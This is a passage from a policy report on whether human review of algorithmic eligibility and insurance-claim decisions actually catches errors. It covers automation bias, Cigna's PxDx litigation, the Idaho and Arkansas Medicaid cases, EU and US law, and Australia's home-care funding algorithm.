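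*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises research finding that people rely too heavily on automation when tasks are complex and time is short. An assessor with 60 files to clear in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, and disagreeing with the AI usually takes longer than agreeing because she has to find and record a reason.

Managers can also discourage reviewers from disagreeing with the software. Anyone who correctly gave several patients an extra week of rehabilitation risked missing the 1% target that HEALTH CARE un-covered reported at naviHealth. Even a careful reviewer can't notice a fact missing from the software's summary if she reads nothing else.

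Training reduces automation bias, but Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites evidence that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. People who have to answer publicly for their decisions seem less prone to it.

Reviewers can also trust software too little. After seeing it make mistakes, some people ignore it even when it is more accurate than they are, which researchers call algorithm aversion. An agency that only warns its staff not to trust the system may replace over-reliance with algorithm aversion.

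### Cigna's PxDx system

Doctors at the American insurer Cigna allegedly signed refusals they had barely looked at. Cigna's PxDx software compares the billing code for a test or treatment with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If they match, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who can approve the refusal.

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal Cigna records, that the company's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims through PxDx over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 claims would take about 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months, and a former Cigna doctor said that signing off 50 took ten seconds. Medical directors received monthly scorecards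 showing how many PxDx cases they had handled.

One of the refused claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, was a physician, and the test had confirmed that he lacked the vitamin. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, even though one would have been hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. Adding a second human reviewer didn't help here because that reviewer applied the same faulty reasoning.

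Cigna calls the reporting a gross mischaracterisation. It says PxDx involves no AI, covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. It also says the check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care, and most patients pay nothing extra after a refusal. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing setting out both sides' cases, Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate but gives no figure of its own. It adds that doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal.

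The 94% doesn't show whether Cigna was right to refuse the other 6%. Appeals wouldn't show much either, since Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. Its best defence is that a doctor can see that two codes don't match without opening the patient's file. If so, the list of accepted codes settles the result, and Cigna needs evidence that the list is right. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that the change would produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million, but neither figure shows how many of the patients refused would have needed the test.

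Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let some of them continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to act in members' interests and had competed unfairly. Under Cigna's health plans, a medical director was to decide what was medically necessary. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), the judge did not accept that an algorithm could make that decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits and three of the six plaintiffs, whose insurance claims, Cigna said, had not been evaluated by PxDx.

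That ruling decided only that the remaining allegations were plausible enough to proceed. Two named plaintiffs are left. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that on 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of three million people. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) gives a trial date of 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

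### How review can excuse a bad system

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks rules requiring human review can do harm even when officials follow them. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed that staff must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. The documents rarely cited evidence that people can do the required checking.

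He begins with a tool that people have good reason to distrust, perhaps because it makes many mistakes. Officials respond by promising that a human will check each result. That promise makes the tool acceptable to the public, so the agency adopts it without fixing it. If the reviewer then misses the mistakes, the human review requirement has helped a bad tool get adopted.

One of Green's examples is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision about COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores as long as the scores didn't determine the sentence, and it upheld the sentence under appeal because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score that never changes a sentence is useless. If it does change some sentences, the court still has to ask whether it is accurate enough.

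Human review can also shift the blame onto junior staff. Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after a false match by facial recognition software. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. Similarly, a nurse who signs 60 care refusals a day could be blamed for a cut-off that she didn't choose.

Green concludes that if officials wouldn't trust a system without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. He would also require agencies to publish their reasons for adopting a system, with evidence that the planned human review works, and to get public approval before using it.

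His first conclusion is too strict for eligibility decisions. Even a very accurate score can't reflect the fact that an applicant's wife went into hospital yesterday if the form has no question about her, and no form can cover everything. An agency can reasonably keep a human reviewer to look for such facts, but it should still have to show that the reviewer finds them, as Green's second demand requires.

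### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. Combinations tended to gain when people alone did better than the AI alone, and to lose when the AI did better.

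Whether human review appears to improve decisions depends on the comparison. Suppose assessors working alone are right in 80% of cases, the software is right in 90%, and assessors using the software are right in 86%. A vendor can truthfully say that its software makes assessors six percentage points more accurate, even though assessors using it are four points less accurate than the software alone. Clinical studies often report only the comparison between clinicians with and without AI. For example, neurosurgeons read brain scans more accurately with AI predictions, but that doesn't show whether they did better than the AI alone.

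Human reviewers could improve on the software's decisions, because people and software often fail on different cases. When the consultants and the AI in the mammography study disagreed, the AI was right about 55% of the time. A person settling those disagreements would have to be right more often than that to beat the AI alone. A consultant who always trusted her own reading would be right only about 45% of the time.

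### When staff did catch the errors

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide whether to investigate reports that a child may be at risk. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20 for the likelihood of future harm. Staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave the highest-risk cases uninvestigated.

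The county later discovered that a technical fault had caused some of the inputs to be miscalculated, so staff had sometimes seen the wrong score. It told researchers about the fault, and De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores the tool should have shown. They could then check whether staff had followed the wrong scores.

Staff often did not follow the score when it was wrong. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only about 30% of the others. After the visits, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that band, which suggests that staff had chosen well. Staff did take the tool into account, since after it was introduced they investigated more of the cases that deserved high scores and fewer of the rest.

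Staff were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases marked as highest risk, and 57% of those marked that way by mistake. Below the highest-risk band, inflated scores had little clear effect on their decisions. Most of the miscalculated scores were close to the correct ones, and even the correct scores were only predictions. The study therefore shows that experienced staff can catch some serious errors, but not how often they do so overall.

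De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the good results. Staff heard the original call and had the access and time to read the county's records, which often contained the correct information when a score was faulty. They had learned to do the job before the tool existed, and they were allowed to disagree with it. The tool showed only a number, with no explanation or summary, which may have encouraged staff to look at the evidence themselves.

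According to Cigna's former employees, its medical directors had almost none of this, since they saw no patient records and spent about a second on each case. The experience of the Allegheny staff may be the hardest condition to preserve. People hired after a tool arrives may never learn to decide without it, so an agency whose reviewers pass a test this year could fail the same test in ten years. Giving new staff some cases without the system's result would help them learn.

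### AI may approve, but only a human may deny

An agency can also divide the work so that less depends on reviewers catching the software's mistakes, for example by letting the system approve applications but never refuse them.

The US Social Security Administration's Quick Disability Determination process comes close to this. Its model only moves likely approvals to the front of the queue, so an eligible person it misses waits longer but doesn't lose her benefit. The agency could go further and let the model approve the claims it picks.

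That would cost money in false approvals. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 7,000 of them are eligible, and the model approves the 3,000 it rates most likely to qualify. If 2% of those approvals are wrong, the agency pays 60 people who don't meet the criteria. If each receives $15,000 a year, an invented figure, the agency loses $900,000 for every year they stay on the benefit, minus whatever examiners would have wrongly paid the same people. But the other 2,940 people get a quick answer and run no risk of a wrong refusal. If examiners would have refused just 2% of them, the system prevents about 59 false denials.

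The people left in the queue can still lose out. Only 4,060 of the remaining 7,000 applicants are eligible, or 58% instead of 70%. An examiner who knows that the model passed over a claim may take that as a reason to refuse it. To prevent this, the agency can send her a random share of the claims that the model would have approved, without telling her which ones they are.

As Cigna describes it, PxDx is an arrangement of this kind, in which the software pays matching claims and a doctor must approve any refusal. The doctor's approval does not protect patients if the doctor approves refusals 50 at a time.

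### AI decides only when it is confident

The other way to divide the work is by difficulty. The system decides the cases it is confident about, whether the answer is yes or no, and leaves the rest to people. Suppose there are 10,000 cases and human assessors would get 10% of them wrong.

| | Cases | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides the cases it is confident about | 6,000 | 1% | 60 |
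| Humans decide the harder cases | 4,000 | 15% | 600 |
| Total with divided work | 10,000 | 6.6% | 660 |
| Humans decide everything | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |

The whole gain comes from the 6,000 easier cases. If humans make 1,000 errors in total and 600 are in the harder cases, the other 400 are in the easier ones, an error rate of about 6.7%. The AI makes 60 errors in the easier cases, 340 fewer. If humans were already wrong in only 1% of those cases, the AI would save time but prevent no errors. So the agency has to measure how accurate its assessors are on the easier cases and can't rely on their overall average.

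It also has to check that the AI's error rate is 1% in the cases where it is confident. If the AI is overconfident and the true rate is 8%, the total rises to 1,080 errors, more than if humans decided every case. An audit can check this fairly cheaply. If a panel reviews 1,000 randomly chosen cases from the 6,000 and finds ten errors, the estimated error rate is 1%, plus or minus about 0.6 points, which is far below the 6.7% at which the gain disappears. The panel should report false denials separately and check whether the errors fall mainly on one group of applicants.

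Finally, the humans have to stay as accurate as before on the harder cases. Assessors who see only difficult files may tire, and if their error rate rises above 23.5%, the gain disappears. They may instead improve, because the agency can give them the time it saved on the other 6,000 cases. They should not see the system's tentative answer, because it has low confidence and they might follow it anyway.

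Whether a case goes to a human should ideally depend on how accurate the human is likely to be, as well as on the system's confidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a method called learning to defer, which takes both into account. A system with 80% confidence in its decision should keep the case if the assessor would be right only 70% of the time, but one with 95% confidence should pass the case to a specialist who would be right 99% of the time.

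An agency can combine the two designs by also sending every confident refusal to a human. Suppose 1,500 of the AI's 6,000 confident decisions are refusals, and 15 of those are wrong. Assessors who decide the 1,500 cases afresh, with the same 6.7% error rate, would approve 14 of the 15 eligible people but also 99 of the 1,485 ineligible ones. Total errors would rise from 660 to 745. The change is worth making if a false denial does nine times as much harm as a false approval, because 14 × 9 = 126 is more than 99, but not if it does five times as much, because 14 × 5 = 70 is less than 99.

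### How to tell whether review works

Time per case is the easiest thing to measure. Software can record how long a reviewer had a file open and which documents she opened. If she approved a refusal in 20 seconds without opening the doctor's report, she can't have checked the decision properly. But a long time proves little, since she may have been doing something else while the file was open.

Override rates are harder to interpret. A reviewer who never disagrees with a system that is known to be wrong in 10% of cases is missing its mistakes. But some official guidance treats too much agreement as a sign that no human is really deciding, and this could push agencies to set a quota for disagreement. Suppose two reviewers each override 50 of 1,000 results from that system:

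| | Overrides that fix a mistake | Overrides that create one | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| First reviewer | 45 | 5 | 60 |
| Second reviewer | 5 | 45 | 140 |

Both reviewers override 5% of results, but the second does no better than if she had picked her 50 cases at random. An independent panel has to judge a sample of the overrides and a sample of the results that reviewers let stand before the override rate can be used as evidence that reviewers catch errors.

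The most direct test is for the agency to add files with deliberately wrong results to the ordinary queue and count how many the reviewers correct. The fault in Allegheny County was an accidental version of this test. In a deliberate test, reviewers should know that planted files exist but not which ones. The files should be invented or copied from closed cases, so that no real applicant gets a wrong decision.

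The planted errors should resemble those the system makes, including wrong approvals, wrong refusals and summaries that omit an important document. They should also be rare. If every fifth file contains a planted error, reviewers will look harder than usual, and the agency will overestimate how many real mistakes they catch. The test should also include files with correct results, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects every result would get a perfect score.

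If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the agency can estimate d at 60%, give or take about ten points. It can estimate f from the correct files. If f is 1% and the system is wrong in 10% of cases, the error rate after review is probably between 4% and 6%. An agency that needs a rate below 5% can't yet rely on this combination of system and reviewers, and would have to plant more errors, improve the system or give its reviewers more time.

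## What do laws and courts already demand?

Laws in Europe and the United States often require a human to take part in an eligibility decision, and some require reasons for the decision. They contain much less about accuracy, and none of the main ones sets a maximum error rate.

### A human decision-maker

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as a refusal of home care. An organisation may fully automate such a decision only if a contract makes automation necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents.

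An organisation that uses health data also needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it must have safeguards in place. A benefits agency will usually need such a law, because a claimant who can't wash without help is hardly free to refuse consent.

An agency might try to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign each result. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), rejected a similar defence in a case about credit. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score but would not disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, and said that its customers made the decisions.

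The CJEU ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, that calculating a score is an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ, the loan applicant, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it.

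As a Verfassungsblog commentary (2023) points out, the result depends on that factual finding about how banks behave. The same would be true of a care score. Suppose 1,000 applicants score below the cut-off and assessors refuse 990 of them. The score then looks like the decision, even if the assessors formally make it. If they visit the applicants and approve 300, it probably doesn't. The CJEU gave no percentage for cases in between. An agency that calculates its own score could also argue that the ruling doesn't apply to it, since it has the information needed to explain the result. A vendor that sells scores to an agency is much closer to SCHUFA's position.

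The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Since February 2026, organisations have had more freedom to automate ordinary decisions, provided they inform the people affected, hear their objections and offer human intervention. Stricter rules still apply to decisions that use health data. An organisation can fully automate these only with explicit consent, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The Act treats a decision as fully automated if no human was meaningfully involved, which is why the ICO asks in its draft guidance whether the official could have changed the result.

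American rules on health insurance focus on refusals. A Medicare Advantage insurer must consider the patient's own medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes when deciding whether care is medically necessary. A physician or another professional with suitable expertise must review any refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. In February 2024, CMS told insurers that they could use software to help predict how long a patient would need care, as nH Predict does, but couldn't end care based on the prediction alone. CMS later proposed separate rules on AI but left them out of the regulations it finalised in April 2025.

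California went further with SB 1120, in force since January 2025. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may refuse, delay or change treatment on grounds of medical necessity, and that person must consider the patient's history and circumstances. The software may not base its result solely on data about a group of patients. Several other states passed related laws in 2025:

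- Texas bars an automated system from making an adverse decision, even in part.
- Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical refusal personally, a rule that took effect in July 2026.
- Maryland has rules similar to California's and requires insurers to review their software's performance at least quarterly.
- Nebraska bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a medical refusal.

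These laws mostly let insurers approve requests automatically, so they resemble the arrangement in which AI may approve but only a human may deny. They don't require an insurer to show that its reviewers catch mistakes. A doctor in California who opens every file but agrees with every wrong refusal may still satisfy the rule about who decides.

Many patients also fall outside state laws, because federal law generally keeps states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves and displaces most state rules for Medicare Advantage. A proposed ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the government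 would have to persuade a judge that the Constitution or an existing federal law overrides the state law.

### Reasons the applicant can use

If an agency in the EU lawfully automates a decision, the person affected can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025.

A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet found she couldn't afford it. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain facts about her equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

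An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive the personal data used, the mathematical formula, her value on each factor and the ranges within which different data are given the same value. He also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information. This is close to the most detailed of the four explanations described earlier, which allows someone else to reproduce the result.

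The CJEU chose a simpler requirement, that the company explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data in a form she can understand. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because most people couldn't use either. The judges suggested that a court might accept an account of how different personal data would have changed the result. For example, the agency could tell Joan, who was two points short of qualifying for home care in the earlier example, that a second recorded fall would have been enough.

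If a language model writes a refusal letter whose reasons had nothing to do with the result, the letter doesn't describe the procedure "actually applied", however clear and plausible it is. But the applicant will rarely be able to prove this from the letter alone.

Trade secrets can limit what she sees, but the company can't withhold information just by declaring it secret. It has to give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against hers. The CJEU rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access when disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

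The ruling covers decisions based solely on automated processing, which leaves a large gap for eligibility decisions. If an assessor genuinely considers a score and then refuses the applicant, the GDPR may not entitle the applicant to an explanation of the score.

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act partly fills this gap. It covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of" the output of certain high-risk systems, even if a human makes the final decision. A person who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the "main elements of the decision taken". That should give Joan the main reasons why she was refused, but may not give her enough detail to repeat the calculation.

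### The AI Act's demand for accuracy

The AI Act counts a system as high-risk if public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use it to evaluate people's eligibility for "essential public assistance benefits and services", including healthcare services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The high-risk category doesn't clearly include systems that private insurers use to refuse treatments, because the Act's entry on health insurance covers only risk assessment and pricing.

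Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Developers must declare each system's accuracy, and the metrics they used to measure it, in its instructions. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, so if a developer declared that its system wrongly denies 20% of eligible applicants, any dispute would be about whether that level is "appropriate" for the benefit concerned.

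Article 9 requires developers to test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose". They must set a pass mark in advance, but they choose it themselves. They also normally assess their own compliance in this area, with no outside body checking the test. A vendor could therefore choose to report 93.5% accuracy, a measure that gives false denials no extra weight.

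Other duties in the Act address problems that an accuracy figure can miss. The data used to build and test the system must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible. Where appropriate, the instructions must report how well the system performs for particular groups. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output.

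The EU has postponed these duties for eligibility systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A recital in the Act states that its definition of AI should not cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so a fixed points score may fall outside the Act even if it determines exactly how much care a person receives.

The GDPR already applies to such a score if it uses personal data. In the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must require organisations to use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures, minimise the risk of errors and correct inaccuracies. This ruling too requires accuracy without setting a figure for it. An agency would struggle to show that it had minimised errors without counting them, but the judges didn't say how it should count them.

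### Why most eligibility tools are not medical devices

Health regulators have more experience of demanding proof from software makers, as the FDA did with IDx-DR. But many eligibility tools fall outside their remit, because both the EU and the US count software as a medical device only if it has a medical purpose.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its manufacturer intends for purposes such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease, or alleviating or compensating for a disability. The US definition of a medical device similarly depends on whether the manufacturer intends the software for diagnosis, treatment or prevention. A program that checks a recorded interview for signs of dementia would normally qualify as a medical device. A program that uses the diagnosis entered on a form to award someone 14 hours of home care usually wouldn't, because its purpose is to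 allocate a service.

Congress made part of this boundary explicit in 2016, when it excluded software for the administrative support of a health care facility from the definition of a device. The exclusion lists "determination of health benefit eligibility" as an example. An insurer or a benefits agency isn't a health care facility, so it would rely mainly on arguing that its software has no medical purpose.

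The boundary makes some sense, because the FDA has no special expertise in how much care a state should fund. But a wrong allocation can injure someone just as a wrong diagnosis can, even if the software behind it has an administrative purpose. For example, a woman might fall because the software allotted her too few hours of help.

Splitting a process in two can also leave the most important step untested. Suppose one program diagnoses dementia and another sets the hours of care. The device regulator would check whether the first program recognises dementia, but not whether the second gives people with that diagnosis the right number of hours. In the EU, the AI Act may cover the second program. The United States has no general equivalent, so Americans have had to challenge such tools in court.

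### Idaho's budget formula

The most thorough court examination of an eligibility formula's statistics comes from Idaho. The case concerned about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities who were covered by Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They qualified for care in an institution but lived at home or in the community, and the state set a budget for each person's care.

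An assessor visited each participant, completed a form of about six pages and entered the answers into a computer. The software, rather than the assessor, then set the dollar amount, starting from a fixed sum and adding or subtracting money for each answer. One participant, K.C., started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, for a total of $30,167.94 before further adjustments.

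In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), Judge Lynn Winmill looked at how the state had built the formula. Most of the original records had dropped out along the way:

| Stage | Records left |
|---|---|
| Participant records from 2009 and 2010 | 3,512 |
| After the state discarded plainly erroneous records | about 2,200 |
| Loaded into the statistical software | 998 |
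| Used to build the formula | 733 |

Only 21% of the original records contributed to the formula. (The judge wrote that 66% went unused, which seems to be a share of the 2,200 left after the first discard.) One record listed a budget of $24 million. Many had identity numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, or lacked information about the person's needs or the claims Medicaid had paid.

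The state replied that 733 records were still enough for a statistically significant sample. But a sample of that size could still be biased, because the missing records could have differed from the rest. The state's own analyst found that the region around Caldwell was substantially underrepresented. Judge Winmill also reasoned that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones and a lack of quality control.

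The state had never checked how many participants received too little. Its programme manager estimated that about 15% of the 3,600 participants (540 people) might need a bigger budget, and its analyst estimated up to 10% (360 people). The state pointed out that the average participant spent less than the authorised amount, but that doesn't help participants whose own budgets are too small.

Another warning was that staff had increased 62% of the budgets they reconsidered, in a human review the state had since abolished. Like the appeal figures in the Medicare Advantage cases, this figure covers only the decisions that were reviewed, so it isn't an error rate for everyone. Judge Winmill treated it as a reason to doubt the formula and to look closely at how the state corrected mistakes.

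He found that process badly flawed as well. Officials raised a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, but nobody had defined the phrase in writing. When they rejected a request, they didn't say why. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and the state didn't pay anyone specifically to help with an appeal. A service coordinator testified that most of her clients couldn't read the notice.

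The assessor recorded participants' abilities in a 20-page booklet, then copied the scores by hand onto worksheets, where an error of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at specific questions and answers in the booklet, but they couldn't copy it or use it at a hearing, because its publisher feared losing sales and wanted to keep the test confidential. Judge Winmill ruled that the risk of uncorrected errors outweighed the publisher's concerns, which the state could reduce by disclosing only the relevant pages under a protective order.

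The judge also rejected the third version of the notice that told people about cuts. He had already rejected two versions because they didn't explain why a budget had fallen. The third let an assessor tick a box marked "observed or verified this change" without saying how. If a carer had told the assessor that a man now dressed himself better, the man could have lost money without learning of the remark or having a chance to dispute it.

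Judge Winmill took his legal test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the U.S. Supreme Court set out how to decide what procedures the government owes someone before it takes away a benefit. Judges weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a wrong decision, the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interests, including the cost. He concluded that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived participants of benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process.

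He gave the state 90 days to submit four plans: to make the booklet available to participants and in their appeals, to ensure each participant had a suitable representative, to define "health and safety", and to improve the formula and test it regularly. He wrote that he was "not requiring perfection" and did not specify an acceptable error rate. The two sides' experts disagreed about how to fix the formula, so he asked them to negotiate a solution before he imposed one.

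The parties settled in 2016, and the state agreed to develop a new system. According to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represented the participants, the state has yet to introduce a fair one, and the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work. A similar dispute over secrecy arose about a possible replacement. A magistrate judge ruled that the state couldn't keep participants from seeing that tool's manual at any stage of the process, including appeals (ACLU of Idaho, 2023).

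### Arkansas and the algorithm that cut care hours

In Arkansas, a court stopped the use of an algorithm without deciding whether it was accurate. For about 17 years, state nurses had used professional discretion to decide how many hours of help disabled people received at home. In January 2016, the Department of Human Services began using an algorithm that sorted each person into one of 23 groups based on the answers to 286 questions. Each group had a set number of hours, and nurses could no longer move someone whose needs didn't fit to another group. In this report's terms, the state had moved from clinical judgement to substitution.

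The Supreme Court of Arkansas' *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) describes how seven people who sued had their weekly hours of care cut by an average of 43%. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with every daily activity, went from 56 hours to 32. Louella Jones, who has cerebral palsy and multiple sclerosis, went from 40 to 19. She testified that she had gone without food because she couldn't prepare meals, and had sat in soiled clothing until her skin became irritated.

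Those losses don't establish how the algorithm performed overall. By May 2016, according to the plaintiffs' own brief, it had cut hours for 47% of people and raised them for 43%. Perhaps the nurses had given some people too much and others too little. The plaintiffs said that people with the most severe disabilities had lost most, but *ARChoices*, a document by their lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas, notes that the department had published no data on who gained and who lost. The lawyers based their view on about 100 people who had come to them for help, and people whose hours had risen had little reason to seek it. A random audit of the nurses' and the algorithm's awards could have settled the question.

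The courts didn't need to settle it, because the department had failed to announce the change properly. State law requires public notice of a new rule's substance. The department's notice covered a new programme name and a rise in the rate for personal care services from $4.19 to $4.50 per 15 minutes, but not the algorithm. Participants were told by letter that they would "continue to receive the same services". The state's supreme court upheld a temporary order protecting the seven plaintiffs, because they would probably win their claim of inadequate notice and money couldn't repair the harm they were suffering.

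Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) reports that a federal judge had already ruled, in a separate case, that the department had not given participants adequate notice of the change in method.

In May 2018, state trial judge Wendell Griffen barred the Arkansas Department of Human Services from using the algorithm to set anyone's hours until it had properly adopted the rule, according to the department's *Court Ordered Information*. Within days, the department issued an emergency rule authorising the same method. Judge Griffen suspended the emergency rule and held the department in contempt of court.

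The state's supreme court reversed the contempt finding in April 2019. The majority held that the department had followed the correct procedure for emergency rules, according to Justia's summary of the decision, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court order* reports that the dissenting chief justice thought the department appeared to have circumvented the judge's order. By the time of the ruling, according to Justia, the department had properly adopted a new rule and the trial court had lifted its ban.

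Returning to nurses' judgement had also been difficult. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* quotes an email from an official at CMS, which oversees Medicaid and paid about 70% of the programme's cost. The official said CMS would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". The plaintiffs' lawyer replied that federal rules didn't require an algorithm and that nurses had used their discretion alongside an electronic assessment before 2016. Meanwhile, 870 applications were waiting and 1,360 people were overdue for their annual assessment.

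The CMS official's concern about subjectivity was reasonable, given how often human assessors disagree. But a consistent method can still assign the wrong number of hours. Neither the email nor the court rulings required evidence that the algorithm measured need better than the nurses did.

### Procedure or a maximum error rate?

The law therefore only partly requires measured error rates. From December 2027, developers of high-risk systems in the EU must test them against thresholds and declare their accuracy. California requires insurers to review their software periodically "to maximize accuracy and reliability". Judge Winmill ordered Idaho to test its formula regularly. None of these requirements specifies how many eligible people a system may wrongly refuse.

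Many lawyers would defend that choice, because good procedure protects people in ways that a numerical limit can't. Even if a system wrongly denies only 3% of eligible applicants, those applicants need to see the reasons, correct the facts and appeal to somebody who can change the result. A fixed limit also needs a reference standard, and an agency could meet the limit by choosing a lenient standard. Public notice can improve the rules before they harm anyone. If Arkansas had announced its algorithm, nurses and disabled people could have questioned the 23 groups in advance. *Technological Due Process*, by the law professor Danielle Citron, describes the problems that arise when programmers translate human policies into code, and the ACLU sees the Idaho case as an example.

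Procedural rights mainly protect the people who use them. By Idaho's higher estimate, 540 of 3,600 people had inadequate budgets. If one in five of the 540 appealed and 62% of those won, appeals would correct about 67 budgets and leave 473 people short. A formula that was wrong for only 5% of participants would leave 180 people short, even if nobody appealed. But if the state kept the original formula, paid for representatives and corrected 80% of the mistakes, only 108 people would remain short. Knowing which reform would help more requires measuring both the errors and how many of them get corrected.

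Correcting the procedure can also fix the legal defect without removing the harm. Arkansas was able to authorise the same algorithm again by issuing a new rule, which would not have helped a person whose hours the algorithm wrongly cut.

A single legal limit for every programme would still be a mistake, because wrong decisions do much more harm in some programmes than in others. But judges who rely on procedure also need error rates. Under the *Mathews* test, they weigh the risk of a wrong decision, and the government owes more safeguards when that risk is greater. In Idaho, Judge Winmill had to work from two officials' rough estimates, one 50% higher than the other, because the state had never kept a count.

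## What happened when Australia let an algorithm set home-care funding?

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set how much home care the Australian government funds for each older applicant, and the assessors who interview applicants are not allowed to change the result. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that the health department had administered this system unreasonably. He did not measure how often the algorithm assigns people the wrong funding level, and nobody else has published a figure.

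### From the interview to the funding level

Assessors use a digital form, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), to interview applicants about their health, daily life and circumstances. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for if an algorithm makes Support at Home decisions?* reports that officials told a 2026 Senate hearing an assessment can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs. About 24% of assessments take place by phone.

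The form contains 11 established clinical scales, and the assessor completes those that seem relevant. One tests how well the applicant moves, others screen for depression or memory problems, and two measure incontinence. An algorithm then uses the answers to place the applicant in one of eight levels of the Support at Home programme. According to Hindustan Times, the lowest level is worth 10,731 Australian dollars a year and the highest 78,106.

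The assessor can also type notes, but the algorithm doesn't use them. If she writes that a man's only carer is about to move away, the note can affect how he plans to spend his funding, but that fact can't raise the amount unless a scored question also captures it.

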